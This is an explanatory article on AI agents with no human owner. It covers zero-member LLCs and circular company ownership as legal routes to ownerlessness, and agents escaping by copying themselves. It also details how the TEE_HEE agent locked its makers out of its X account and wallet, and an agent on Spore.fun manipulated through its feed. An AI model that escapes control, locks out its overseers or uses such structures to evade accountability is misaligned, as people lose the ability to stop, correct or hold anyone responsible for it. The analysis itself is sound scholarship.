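# AI agents with no human owner, and whether law can tie every agent to a person

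## What it means for an AI agent to have no human behind it

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Developers today usually build one around a large language model, which interprets the situation and chooses the next action, such as sending an email, running code, or paying for a service. Nearly every agent works for someone. For example, a shop might use one to answer customers, and a programmer might leave one fixing bugs overnight. An ownerless agent is a running agent that lacks a legal owner, a human able to stop it, or a human who benefits from it. Researchers have begun to write about such agents because much hopeful thinking about advanced AI assumes that a human stands behind every system.

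The usual definitions of an AI agent assume that it acts for a human. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets in which AI agents trade, defines them as "autonomous systems that perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals". A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it answers. The term comes from law and economics, where someone selling a house is the estate agent's principal. The launcher is the person or firm that starts a particular agent. Launcher and principal are often the same, but an employee may launch an agent for an employer. The developer of the underlying model need not be connected to either, and may supply millions of launchers it knows little about.

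### The case that agents keep people included

The hopeful picture of a world with many powerful AI systems rests on a short argument, to which ownerless agents are an exception:

1. Where there are many capable AI systems, each one faces others that can outbid it, resist it or report it, so no single system gets its way.
2. That balance protects people only if people's interests carry weight in it. Systems indifferent to humans could balance one another perfectly well and still divide the land and the electricity among themselves.
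3. People's interests do carry weight if every capable system serves some human, since each system then adds its principal's interests to the bargaining.
4. A capable agent that serves nobody has weight in the balance and adds no human interest to it.

An ownerless agent therefore weakens the picture even if it never breaks a law.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a historical case for balance between humans and AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work). Rival species and rival human groups with clashing goals have often settled into arrangements short of catastrophe, and the author sees no reason to expect different odds between humans and AGI. This argument applies to parties that each hold power. In an economy full of AI, people would hold power only if something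 gave it to them, and agents loyal to them are the obvious candidate.

Séb Krier gives the fullest version of this picture in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough, and he thinks AI agents will make it so. He expects many specialised agents rather than a single AGI, because running the most general model for every small job would cost too much. Each person would have an advocate, "closely tied to you, its principal", that bargains with everyone else's. In his example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. The state would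 still enforce contracts and limit what people may bargain over, and it could provide vouchers so that poor people have agents too.

That street could also include an agent with money and no principal. Under Krier's scheme, willingness to pay decides commercial matters, so the ownerless agent would count for as much as a parent with the same sum, although no one's health depends on whether its bid succeeds. In matters of community value, each person has an equal vote, which excludes the ownerless agent as long as the system can tell people from programs. Krier also relies on competition to keep agents loyal, since users will drop the ones that serve them badly. An agent with no user does not face that pressure, though its customers, if it has any, can still go elsewhere.

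Alex Obadia (2026) also looks forward to an era in which AI agents are "our faithful representatives", in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes persistent agents that represent a user's goals, values and constraints, along with an index of their worth that takes into account how much human oversight they still need. An agent that needs almost no oversight is more useful to its owner, but the owner could also disappear for months before anyone noticed a difference.

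Most of the published objections would stand even if every agent had an owner. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a crowd of roughly equal AIs with different goals would not save people. The worry, as the blog Bayesian Investor explains it, is that the AIs might cooperate so well that they function as one, and humans would then face something like an unchecked government that has little need of them.

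*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough. It holds that economies and states serve people fairly well today because they cannot run without them. Pay for labour has taken about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending, which comes mainly from what people earn, makes up around 70% of it. If AI replaces that labour, agents may go on serving their principals loyally while most people have few means to instruct them. The paper mentions self-owned AI in only one sentence, which says that some systems "may even effectively own themselves". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers handing over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people cannot switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods. Every system in that scenario could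 have an owner who had still lost control of it. A loyal agent may also harm everyone except its principal. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that runs an online business and resorts to unfair price discrimination.

Human principals may therefore not be enough to keep people included, and some agents may not need one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects some agents to represent individuals or organisations, while others may operate independently in pursuit of goals that society broadly agrees on. An independent agent of this kind would resemble a charitable endowment that keeps feeding people after its founder dies. The problem for the hopeful picture is an agent that has no principal and benefits nobody.

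### Legal persons, bank accounts and wallets

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being is one, and so is a company, which people create by registering it with the state and which holds its assets in its own name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a status that communities confer to solve practical problems. A company has no body to bring to court, so lawmakers require it to have a registration, a designated agent whom others can deal with on its behalf, and a headquarters. An AI agent ordinarily has none of these. The law treats it as somebody's software, and when it signs up for a service, the party to the contract is a person or a company.

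A program can operate a bank account with its owner's login, but it cannot open one in its own name. A bank account is a contract under which the bank owes the customer the balance, so the law must recognise the customer. Rules against money laundering also require banks in most countries to check who the customer is and, if it is a company, which people are behind it.

A crypto wallet works differently because names play no part in it. It begins with a private key, a very large secret number that a program can generate in a fraction of a second. Software computes a public address from the key, and the address serves as an account number. To make a payment, whoever holds the key uses it to sign a message. The thousands of computers that keep the blockchain, the shared public ledger of payments, check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money, and then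 they record the transfer. Any person, even a thief, or any piece of software that can use the key controls the money.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) borrow the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, a recognised right to act, and control, the ability to act whether or not anyone recognises the right. A bank's books track authority, while a blockchain tracks control. A judge may correctly rule that the money in a dead man's crypto wallet belongs to his daughter, but nobody can move it without the key.

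### Owner, controller, beneficiary

Because right and power can be separated like this, any agent raises three separate questions: who holds legal title to it (the owner), who can stop or change it (the controller), and who receives what it earns (the beneficiary).

An AI agent's owner, controller and beneficiary can be three different parties without anything being wrong. In one hypothetical case, a small company paid for and owns an agent that translates film subtitles for a fee. The freelancer who launched it is the controller because only he has the server password. The company has promised the profits to an animal shelter, which makes the shelter the beneficiary.

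If the freelancer dies and nobody else knows the password, the agent still has an owner and a beneficiary but no controller. Nobody can change it, and nobody can stop it unless the hosting firm agrees to switch off the server. If the shelter closes and the fees pile up in a wallet that pays only for more server time, the agent loses its beneficiary but still has an owner and a controller. Legal ownership is the hardest of the three to lose. When a company dissolves, whatever it still owned passes to the Crown under English law, and when a person dies there is usually an heir. Ownership can also be split, with the developer owning the model, the launcher the instructions, and a cloud firm the machine. An agent that people describe as ownerless may well have an owner but lack a controller.

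### Four ways to end up ownerless

The simplest way for an AI agent to end up with no human behind it is abandonment. The person who launched it dies, loses the password or stops caring, and the program keeps running. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, add the case of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain and may stop taking part. They point out that nothing on the blockchain marks the moment of abandonment. The agent's wallet pays as before, but the principal no longer watches or corrects the agent. In one of their invented examples, a family owns an agent but cannot control it, because they hold the death certificate, the will and a court order but have no address at which to serve them.

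A launcher can also lock himself out on purpose. He runs the agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents, and has the agent generate its private key there, where nobody outside ever sees it. The hardware then issues a remote attestation, a signed statement that a particular program is running inside the TEE. Strangers who have read that program's code can then check that the launcher kept no way back in. The attraction is that people will trust the agent with money if they know that its maker cannot take it. How firmly the lock holds varies with what Hu and Rong call infrastructural hardness, the extent to which the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse.

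A company can also own an agent that makes the company's decisions. If the humans behind the company leave, a claimant who searches the register will still find an owner, but no human behind it. The company can do things for the agent that a wallet alone cannot, such as sign a lease. It may even be able to open a bank account, if the bank does not require a human behind the company.

Escape differs from the other three routes because it happens against the operator's will. The agent copies itself, or the passwords it works with, to computers that the operator does not control, and continues operating from there. The operator keeps legal title, as the owner of a stolen car does, and has good reason to track down the agent with help from cloud firms and the police, whereas no operator is pursuing an abandoned agent. An agent could also combine these routes by escaping with some money and paying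 a person to register a company for it.

### Whether the gap matters

Ownerless agents may matter little. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) predicts that most agents will be human proxies, controlled by their owners from activation to decommissioning. It predicts that independent agents that seek their own survival are "unlikely to predominate" because they have limited economic use and pose considerable risks. That is a good reason to doubt that many people will build such agents deliberately, but agents can also lose their owners through abandonment, which nobody has to plan. Ownerless agents may also stay poor, since they must earn enough to cover their own computing while competing with agents whose owners can fund and repair them. Most would be easy to stop because they run on rented servers, and the hosting firm can end the rental. Even agents on blockchains can be put under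 pressure, according to Hu and Fangting, because websites can refuse to list them and the issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze their funds.

Another worry is that ownerless agents will persist. An agent on a blockchain freezes when it runs out of money, but anyone who sends it a small sum, even decades later, restarts it. An agent that earns enough to cover its server costs doesn't need that help, and one that pays no human can put all its profit into growth. Hu and Fangting compare these agents to feral animals, which do harm because they are good at surviving. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States. Their paper is speculative design, an imagined contest between rule-makers and attackers that they played out with the help of language models. It makes the mechanisms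 plausible but doesn't show how common they will be.

Whether ownerless agents could upset a balance among AI systems depends on how many there are and how much wealth they hold. Those facts matter much less to a person whom one of them has injured. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that does some harm years after its owner's death, when a search for the responsible person finds nobody. The victim would be in the same position even if no other ownerless agents existed.

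## The zero-member LLC: a company with no human owner

The victim in that story would be better off if the agent belonged to a company they could sue. People ordinarily own the company, so the agent is still connected to them through it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law lets those owners leave the company. He introduced the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He thought a company without owners would be a useful legal form for software that controlled its own bitcoin.

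His vehicle is the limited liability company, or LLC, a type of American business whose owners do not have to pay its debts themselves. The owners, called members, run the company under a private contract, the operating agreement. They can arrange almost everything as they like, whereas a traditional corporation comes with a structure of shareholders, directors and meetings. In a zero-member LLC, the last member has left, and the company continues to act according to the rules, or the software, named in its operating agreement.

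### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the construction as follows:

1. A founder, who would usually also be the agent's launcher, files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular program decides, subject to any conditions in the agreement.
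3. The founder transfers to the company the machine that runs the program and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

The agreement in step 2 gives the program's decisions legal effect. Software cannot make a contract itself, but the parties to a contract can tie their obligations to an outside fact, as when the interest on a loan follows a published rate. A program's output can serve as such a fact if a court can verify what the output was. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. The company remains the legal person, and the program's choices count as the company's acts. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, and one of Bayern's examples is a simple online broker of cloud computing.

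Bayern draws one objection to step 2 from the work of his colleague Lauren Scholz, who argues that a contract deferring to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. He replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary.

After step 4, the company owns the program but has no owner itself. No one inside the company can stop or change the program, although the state can still regulate the company or dissolve it. Depending on what the founder arranged, the program might send its surplus to the founder, a charity or nobody. Lawsuits are a practical weakness, because a court can rule against a company that fails to respond. Bayern proposes hiring a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company.

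### The ninety-day rule

Whether step 4 works depends on what happens to an LLC when its last member leaves. Each state has its own LLC act, and many follow the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model drafted by the Uniform Law Commission. Under section 701(a)(3) of the model, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Minnesota's LLC act dissolves a company after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

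If that rule were mandatory, a zero-member LLC would have to begin closing down after 90 days. Bayern says, with good evidence, that it is a default rule, which applies only where the members have not agreed otherwise. Section 105(c) lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. In their comment on section 701, the drafters also described everything in that section as a default except dissolution by a court or by state officials.

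New York allows a company more time without members. Under section 701(a)(4), a company with no members dissolves unless the gap is temporary. Bayern and colleagues quote the limit as 180 days or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". The agreement can therefore set a different period, but it is less clear whether that period can be unlimited, since a period normally ends. A cautious founder might avoid the question by specifying five hundred years.

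For Delaware, where many American companies register, Bayern cites the policy in section 18-1101(b) of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". That policy would help a lawyer defending an unusual agreement, but it does not settle how long a company may go without members. Virginia's act supports Bayern more directly, because it allows an LLC to begin with no members and sets no default time limit for finding any.

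These provisions exist because some firms form companies in advance and hold them until a customer wants one. The drafters of the uniform act deliberately allowed for this. Bayern can fairly say that lawmakers have already accepted companies without members. But they accepted them as a stage before the owners join, and a judge could hold that an indefinite gap is different.

The company would also continue for a time after dissolution, in a stage called winding up, when it pays its debts, sells its property and can still sue. Winding up can last for years, and people who are not members may carry it out, so Bayern thinks a program could control the company during that time too. The program's task, however, would be to close the business.

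### Whether the courts would go along

Matthew Scherer is the main critic of Bayern's reading. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) argues that an LLC stops being an LLC once its last member has gone. New York's act defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Bayern points out that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same act provides for a company with no members. If such a company can exist for 180 days, the definition can't be what prevents it from existing longer.

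Scherer also relies on the uniform act's division of LLCs into member-managed and manager-managed companies, since a company with no people in it seems to be neither. But the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other. He also takes the phrase "him or her", which New York's act uses for a manager, as a sign that the legislature had humans in mind. That argument is weak, because New York has allowed one company to manage another for decades.

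Bayern has the better argument about the wording. Scherer's stronger point is that judges will not follow the wording to a result they find absurd. Bayern answers with a hypothetical case in which a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the company and sue. Bayern doubts that they have suffered any wrong that would let them sue. If the court declared the company dissolved, it would also have to decide what to do with the house, and he sees no reason of justice to return it to a seller who has already been paid.

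The example is favourable because nobody in it has lost anything. A founder's children would have a much better reason to sue. If they could persuade a court that the founder never validly gave up the company, they might inherit everything it had earned. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, raises a similar danger for corporations that have never issued shares. The founder's successors might claim the shares to remove the program from control.

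German lawyers have argued about ownerless companies since 1915. As Bayern and colleagues explain, a German limited company can lose its only member by accident, for example by inheriting that member's shares. Some scholars think such a company can last indefinitely, and others think that any act that would create one is void. The prevailing view is that it can exist for a transitional period and must then dissolve. American judges are not bound by that view, but a judge who accepted Bayern's reading of the statute and disliked the result could easily adopt it as a compromise.

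### Companies that own each other

Bayern proposes other structures in case a court holds that every LLC must have a member. In the most important one, the founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts the program in charge of its decisions. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, as the strictest reading of the statute requires, but neither has a human member.

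In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that the statutes allow a company with no members but accepts that two companies that own each other would work. Lawmakers have long known that corporate managers could use circular ownership to entrench themselves, and Delaware generally bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. LLC acts usually contain no such rule, and Bayern notes that neither company would need to vote anyway. Britain and Switzerland, however, prohibit this kind of circular ownership.

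In another of Bayern's structures, the company has human members who legally own it but cannot control it. He imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to become a member, and an agreement under which 990 must approve any change. Eleven members could then block a change, and the founder pays 20 to always vote no. Four friends could do much the same by requiring unanimous consent and promising one another not to interfere. Bayern distinguishes this from a company where the founder stays on as the only member, because a sole member could by default rewrite the agreement and take the money.

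Finally, a founder could lie and name a nonexistent member in the operating agreement. These agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the fraud and then prove it.

Tying every agent to a person is therefore harder than it first appears. Requiring every LLC to have a member would not stop the pair of companies, and requiring that member to be human would stop the pair but not the 1,000 strangers. To cover the strangers, a legislature would have to require a human with real power over the program, and registration papers do not show who has that power.

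### How one state's permission reaches the others

Bayern needs only one state to accept his construction. American courts generally follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Delaware's Supreme Court called the doctrine well established in a 2005 case, *VantagePoint v. Examen*. It spares a company that operates in fifty states from following fifty sets of rules about who may vote. A founder could therefore form a zero-member LLC in a state that accepts the construction and do business in the others. Illinois law, for instance, bars officials from denying an outside corporation permission to do business merely because its home state has different internal rules.

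As exceptions, California applies some of its own corporate rules to companies that operate mainly there, and New York applies some of its rules on directors' liability to outside corporations. LoPucki thinks these exceptions would hardly affect a company run by software, because they concern shareholders' meetings, elections and directors, which such a company would either lack or have only on paper. Several European countries have required a company to be formed where its headquarters are. But in the 1999 *Centros* case, the European Court of Justice allowed a company formed in Britain to do all its business in Denmark, and LoPucki believes a treaty probably gives Delaware companies similar freedom in Germany.

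He considers the doctrine's name misleading because the state of formation also decides how much human participation a company needs and what the public may learn about it. Both matter to outsiders, which is also a reason to doubt Bayern's confidence that other states would stay out. The doctrine makes most sense for disputes among people who chose to join a company, and a court might not extend it to a company with no such people.

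### Why LoPucki thinks a ban would fail

LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's legal argument and is alarmed by it. He identifies four features of company law that leave people exposed to what he calls algorithmic entities, companies that a program controls without human participation:

- Programs can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and not just American LLCs.
- A company can move quickly from one country's or state's rules to another's.
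- Governments, especially American ones, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter.
- Governments compete to sell company charters, and any government that tries to regulate loses the business to others.

Bayern had thought that an ordinary corporation could not be autonomous, because its directors must be human. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document provided that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter and accepted an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the company in good standing. LoPucki was behind the company all along, so the experiment shows only that the state did not object to the paperwork, and a court might be more demanding.

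To show how hard it is to find out who controls a company, LoPucki cites an experiment by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues. They sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Requiring a named human director might not help much either, because people can be hired to serve as directors. He cites two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies.

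LoPucki's argument against a ban rests mainly on competition between jurisdictions. Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC acts if they disliked his idea. LoPucki replies that states earn income from charters, which supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. He argues that a state enacting a ban would lose customers without preventing anything, because founders would buy the same company elsewhere and existing companies could move. He imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a company in all ten could expect one to survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65%. But governments often act together after a scandal, and if all ten made the same decision, the chance would be only 10%.

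Some later events support LoPucki. Vermont has a type of LLC that members can govern partly or wholly through a blockchain, and Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. Delaware has since had a proposal for companies run by AI. But LoPucki was too pessimistic about ownership disclosure. He cited an estimate that an earlier bill requiring companies to identify their human owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress later enacted the Corporate Transparency Act, though passing a disclosure law doesn't guarantee disclosure in practice.

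LoPucki also concedes that a government keeps power over whatever is inside its territory. It can seize a company's local property or attach conditions to doing business there, within constitutional limits on interfering with trade between states. A state could therefore regulate a company that operates there even if it was formed elsewhere. He argues that governments have generally chosen not to do this. The obstacle he describes is thus largely political, and harm done by an ownerless company could persuade governments to act.

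Bayern and LoPucki also disagree about whether such companies add any danger. Bayern argues that a program can already do nearly everything through one willing human who owns a company and follows its instructions. LoPucki answers that this human is a safeguard, because almost anyone would refuse some orders and the police can threaten anyone with prison. A program with its own company doesn't depend on such a person, and it can set up copies of itself quickly. The strength of the safeguard depends on how much the human knows. A hired director with 4,000 companies is unlikely to notice what one of them is doing, although the police could at least question him.

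### A company as a target for lawsuits

Gervais and Nay (2023) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same law in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*. They expect that nonhuman entities not directed by humans may enter the legal system for the first time, and they think the system is more prepared for this than many people believe. They would put AI systems into legal forms instead of trying to ban powerful AI, since a company gives courts an entity to act against. They also want researchers to build law into agents and to train other AI systems to check compliance. In a newspaper article, they note that some states already allow an LLC to have no human owner, for example when all the partners have died. Legislators probably weren't thinking of AI when they allowed this.

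Their proposal would help the victim from the start of this section only if the company had money, because a court can order an empty company to pay and the victim will still get nothing. A human owner would not necessarily change that, since owners of an LLC are not normally liable for its debts, but investigators would have someone to question and perhaps prosecute. Putting an agent into a company therefore works best if the law requires the company to hold insurance or a reserve. Otherwise, a founder could use a company mainly to shield himself from liability, one of the motives LoPucki lists.

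### No proven example

The 2019 exchange contains no documented zero-member LLC run by software, and no court ruling on one. According to Bayern, one of Scherer's complaints was that nobody had done it before. Bayern thought that questions such as who could sue would have no answers "until we see the structures in practice". It is harder to judge whether such a company has appeared since then. An Ohio company linked to an AI agent called Manfred may be run by software, but a company run by software may still have a human member.

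Public records would not show whether a zero-member LLC exists. Under the uniform act, founders file a certificate with basic details, such as the company's name, address and registered agent (the contact who receives legal papers), but they keep the operating agreement private. A zero-member LLC could be doing business today and look like any other LLC, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none exists. A court would rule on the arrangement only if someone discovered it and had a reason to challenge it. Customers who are getting what they paid for don't know about the arrangement and have no reason to challenge it.

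## TEE_HEE: an agent built to lock out its makers

No one has documented a zero-member LLC run by software, but an agent whose makers had locked themselves out of it ran in public in 2024. On 29 October, six people from Nous Research, which develops open language models, and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research firm Flashbots, launched the agent, TEE_HEE, on X (formerly Twitter) as @tee_hee_he. It also had a wallet on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. The makers wanted to prove that no human, themselves included, could post from the account or spend from the wallet.

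The agent itself did little beyond posting every 30 minutes. Its first post gave its wallet address. *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*, a crypto news report from ChainCatcher, describes its account as similar to those of other AI characters that post nonsense.

### The problem of the hidden human

Many AI characters on X have a human operator who holds the password, and some operators copy the AI's words into X by hand. An operator could write a post himself or delete one of the AI's, and followers couldn't tell. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine that had a man hidden inside. Nobody can verify an operator's promise not to interfere, and people can't forget a password on purpose, so TEE_HEE's makers needed a password that no human had ever seen.

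*TEE-enabled Social Games* describes a weaker version that Teleport had tried earlier that month. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) held permission to post from the account of Bobu, a cartoon character, and let one fan use it exactly once. Whoever had granted the permission could withdraw it at any time on X's settings page. TEE_HEE's makers set out to remove that kind of human access.

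### How the program took over the account

The processor encrypts the memory that a program in a TEE uses, so the operating system and the server's administrator see only scrambled data. TEE_HEE used Intel's TDX, which seals off a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The makers set up this virtual machine with no administrator login or remote access. The server's administrator could stop it but not look inside.

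The wallet was the easy part. The program generated its private key inside the TEE and never sent it to any outside service. The X account was harder, because a human had to open it and therefore knew its first password. The program took it over in three steps:

1. The makers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program operated a web browser, checked that the account had no recovery option, and replaced the password with one it had generated.
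2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email address. It then removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all open sessions, so a maker who was still logged in somewhere lost access.
3. It obtained an access token from X, a credential that lets software read and post without a browser. Posting through a browser would have been clumsier and more likely to trigger X's checks for unusual activity.

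After that, a maker who clicked "forgot password" would have sent the reset message to a mailbox he could no longer open.

### What an outsider could check

Nobody could watch this happen, so the makers needed remote attestation to make it believable. Right after changing the password, the program had the hardware produce a signed statement called a quote. The quote contained a hash of the software, a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. It also recorded the machine's security status and ended in a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. The program could add its own text to the quote, and it added the name of the X account. According to the published code, it could produce a quote with that name only after taking over the account. Anyone who read the code and matched it to the quote could conclude that the takeover had happened.

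Phala, the company whose Dstack framework the agent ran on, says an outsider has to verify that the TEE is genuine, that the operating system is the published one and has no back door, and that it loads only the published program. The evidence for the last point is a running log in the processor. Whenever the system loads a component, the processor replaces the log's current value with a hash of that value and the component's hash. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they load. Phala published the hashes, and anyone who repeats the calculation should get the value in the quote.

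The checks were incomplete. The file that specified which program the system would load also contained API keys, which are passwords for online services, so the makers could not publish it. Phala used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact about a file without revealing the file, to show that it specified the right program. The proof covered only one line of the file, and outsiders had to trust the makers about the rest. Phala also admitted that rebuilding the operating system from its source code did not yet produce an identical copy. Most followers would have relied on someone else to do the checking anyway.

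Attestation also doesn't show that the program works correctly. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide on Flashbots' forum, warns that even a verified build guarantees only that the software matches its source code, so someone still has to review that code for mistakes.

About half an hour after the makers announced the agent, someone created a cryptocurrency called $TEE, whose paper value rose to $45 million by Phala's account. Phala overstated the evidence when it told buyers that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no connection with the token. The attestation could help show that the sealed program had not created the token, but not what people connected with the project were doing on their own computers. Nous Research said that the experiment had no affiliation with any token, and readers had to take that on trust.

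### A seven-day lock with a power switch

The makers planned to give up the X account only temporarily. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials in a log that the human administrator could read, and he could then recover the account or pass it to another AI. Nous Research published this plan at launch, so its post does not record what happened on the seventh day. The post describes no similar release for the wallet's private key.

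The lockout kept the makers from reading the password, posting as the agent or editing its code, but they could still stop it at any time during those seven days. They ran it on a single machine, and Nous Research wrote that the makers could "simply pull the power plug". If the wallet key existed only in the sealed machine, cutting the power would also have left the agent's ether out of everyone's reach.

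Other parties also had some power over the agent:

| Party | Could it get the password or wallet key? | What else could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| The makers | The X password after seven days; the plan included no release of the wallet key | Switch off the machine |
| The server's host | Not without defeating the TEE | Switch off the machine |
| OpenRouter, which passes requests to language models | No | Refuse requests or return altered text |
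| Cock.li, the email provider | Not directly, but it could probably have used the mailbox to reset the X password | Close the mailbox |
| X | It runs the account and does not need the password | Suspend the account or delete posts |
| Intel | Not from a distance | Use its signing keys to vouch for a false TEE |

The agent's dependence on OpenRouter weakened the claim of autonomy the most. The language model, which chose the agent's words, ran outside the TEE, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If OpenRouter had returned sentences written by a person, the sealed program would have posted them, and the attestation would still have been valid. The makers had proved that they couldn't type into the account, but not that the model had written the posts.

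Nous Research describes the agent as having "exclusive ownership" of its account and argues that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By that standard, a thief who can keep others from taking back stolen goods owns them. Legally, the makers probably still owned their copy of the software. They were also controllers in one respect, because they could stop the agent, although nobody could change it for a week. The wallet had no beneficiary, because no human had a right to its ether or a way to spend it.

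### Why people build agents they cannot control

TEE_HEE was partly a stunt, but other developers have locked up agents for commercial reasons. For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, was among the speakers.

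The main motive was distrust of whoever would otherwise hold the keys. In crypto markets, the people behind a token sometimes sell all their holdings at once, leaving other buyers with worthless tokens. One developer said that people trust an agent in this market because it holds the keys itself, so no human can do that to them. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody has left a back door. Other interviewees distrusted the companies that run centralised systems. The creator of a social app valued continuity, because an agent can keep carrying out a group's policy after its members leave, and nobody has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. Such an agent could also keep running after everyone had lost interest.

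One interviewee also thought that AIs would not trick people as humans do, which is a poor reason because language models make false statements and people can manipulate them. Hu and colleagues see this unreliability as creating the central dilemma, since the TEE protects depositors from a dishonest founder but also prevents an honest founder from correcting a program that goes wrong. The danger became clear on Spore.fun, a platform where agents create other agents, when adversaries flooded one agent's X feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

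An off switch would reduce this danger, but depositors would then have to trust the person holding it. A developer at a cloud provider added that it is hard to prove an agent has stopped for good, since someone could restart it, and suggested giving human "counselors" the power to veto unusual or risky actions. Others doubted the lock was as strong as it sounded. A games developer said most of today's agents fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or API access.

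The builders also worried about liability. One of them described a coin that someone else had launched around the team's agent. This developer believed that the team was still legally responsible for whatever the agent did, because the team controlled whether it kept running. Anyone who shares that belief has a reason to give up that control in the hope of escaping responsibility. But a court could still hold someone responsible for releasing an agent that he knew he could not correct.

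The study is better evidence of the reasons builders give than of how common those reasons are. Hu and colleagues recruited interviewees through known developers and referrals, and acknowledge that this may have produced a group with similar views. Five of the thirteen worked for decentralised computing firms, which stand to gain if more people want locked agents. The researchers did not interview anyone as a victim of such an agent. Many builders admitted that they had not fully anticipated the problems before deployment. This admission is more convincing because it goes against their interest.

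### How responsibility spreads across the layers

Hu and Rong ask who could decisively intervene when an agent must stop or change. Their idea of infrastructural hardness applies to six layers:

- the cables and data centres
- the internet's protocols
- the blockchain
- the networks that rent out computers belonging to many independent owners
- the TEE
- the agent itself

An agent is harder to override if it runs on many machines, holds its own keys, has code that nobody can alter, and has enough money to keep paying for computing. Failure in any one of these areas can bring it down. TEE_HEE's keys and code were well protected, but its reliance on one machine left it very vulnerable.

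An agent can also be made hard to override for only one kind of decision. Hu and Rong cite Freysa, an experiment in which an AI agent guarded a prize fund. People tried to persuade it to pay out, and they had no other way to override its decisions about the money.

Hu and Rong then consider who is responsible when such an agent causes harm. The cable company carries encrypted traffic that it cannot read. The computers that run the blockchain process every valid payment, whatever it is for. The owner of a rented machine can't see what is running in its TEE, and the chip maker designed the TEE so that nobody could. The agent made the decision, but no one can sue it. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" because every human in the chain has a good reason to blame another layer.

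They are persuasive about blame but less so about control. The owner of a rented machine may be unable to see what the program is doing, but he can still turn the machine off, and a court can tell him which machine it is. They also give too little weight to the launcher, who chose the program, gave it money and decided to lock it. TEE_HEE's makers publicly announced their part in it. The problem is more serious when the launcher is anonymous or dead, or when the agent can move among machines in many countries. Even if the police find the launcher and a court punishes him, the agent may continue, because he never had the password.

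### What the 2025 attacks did to the claim

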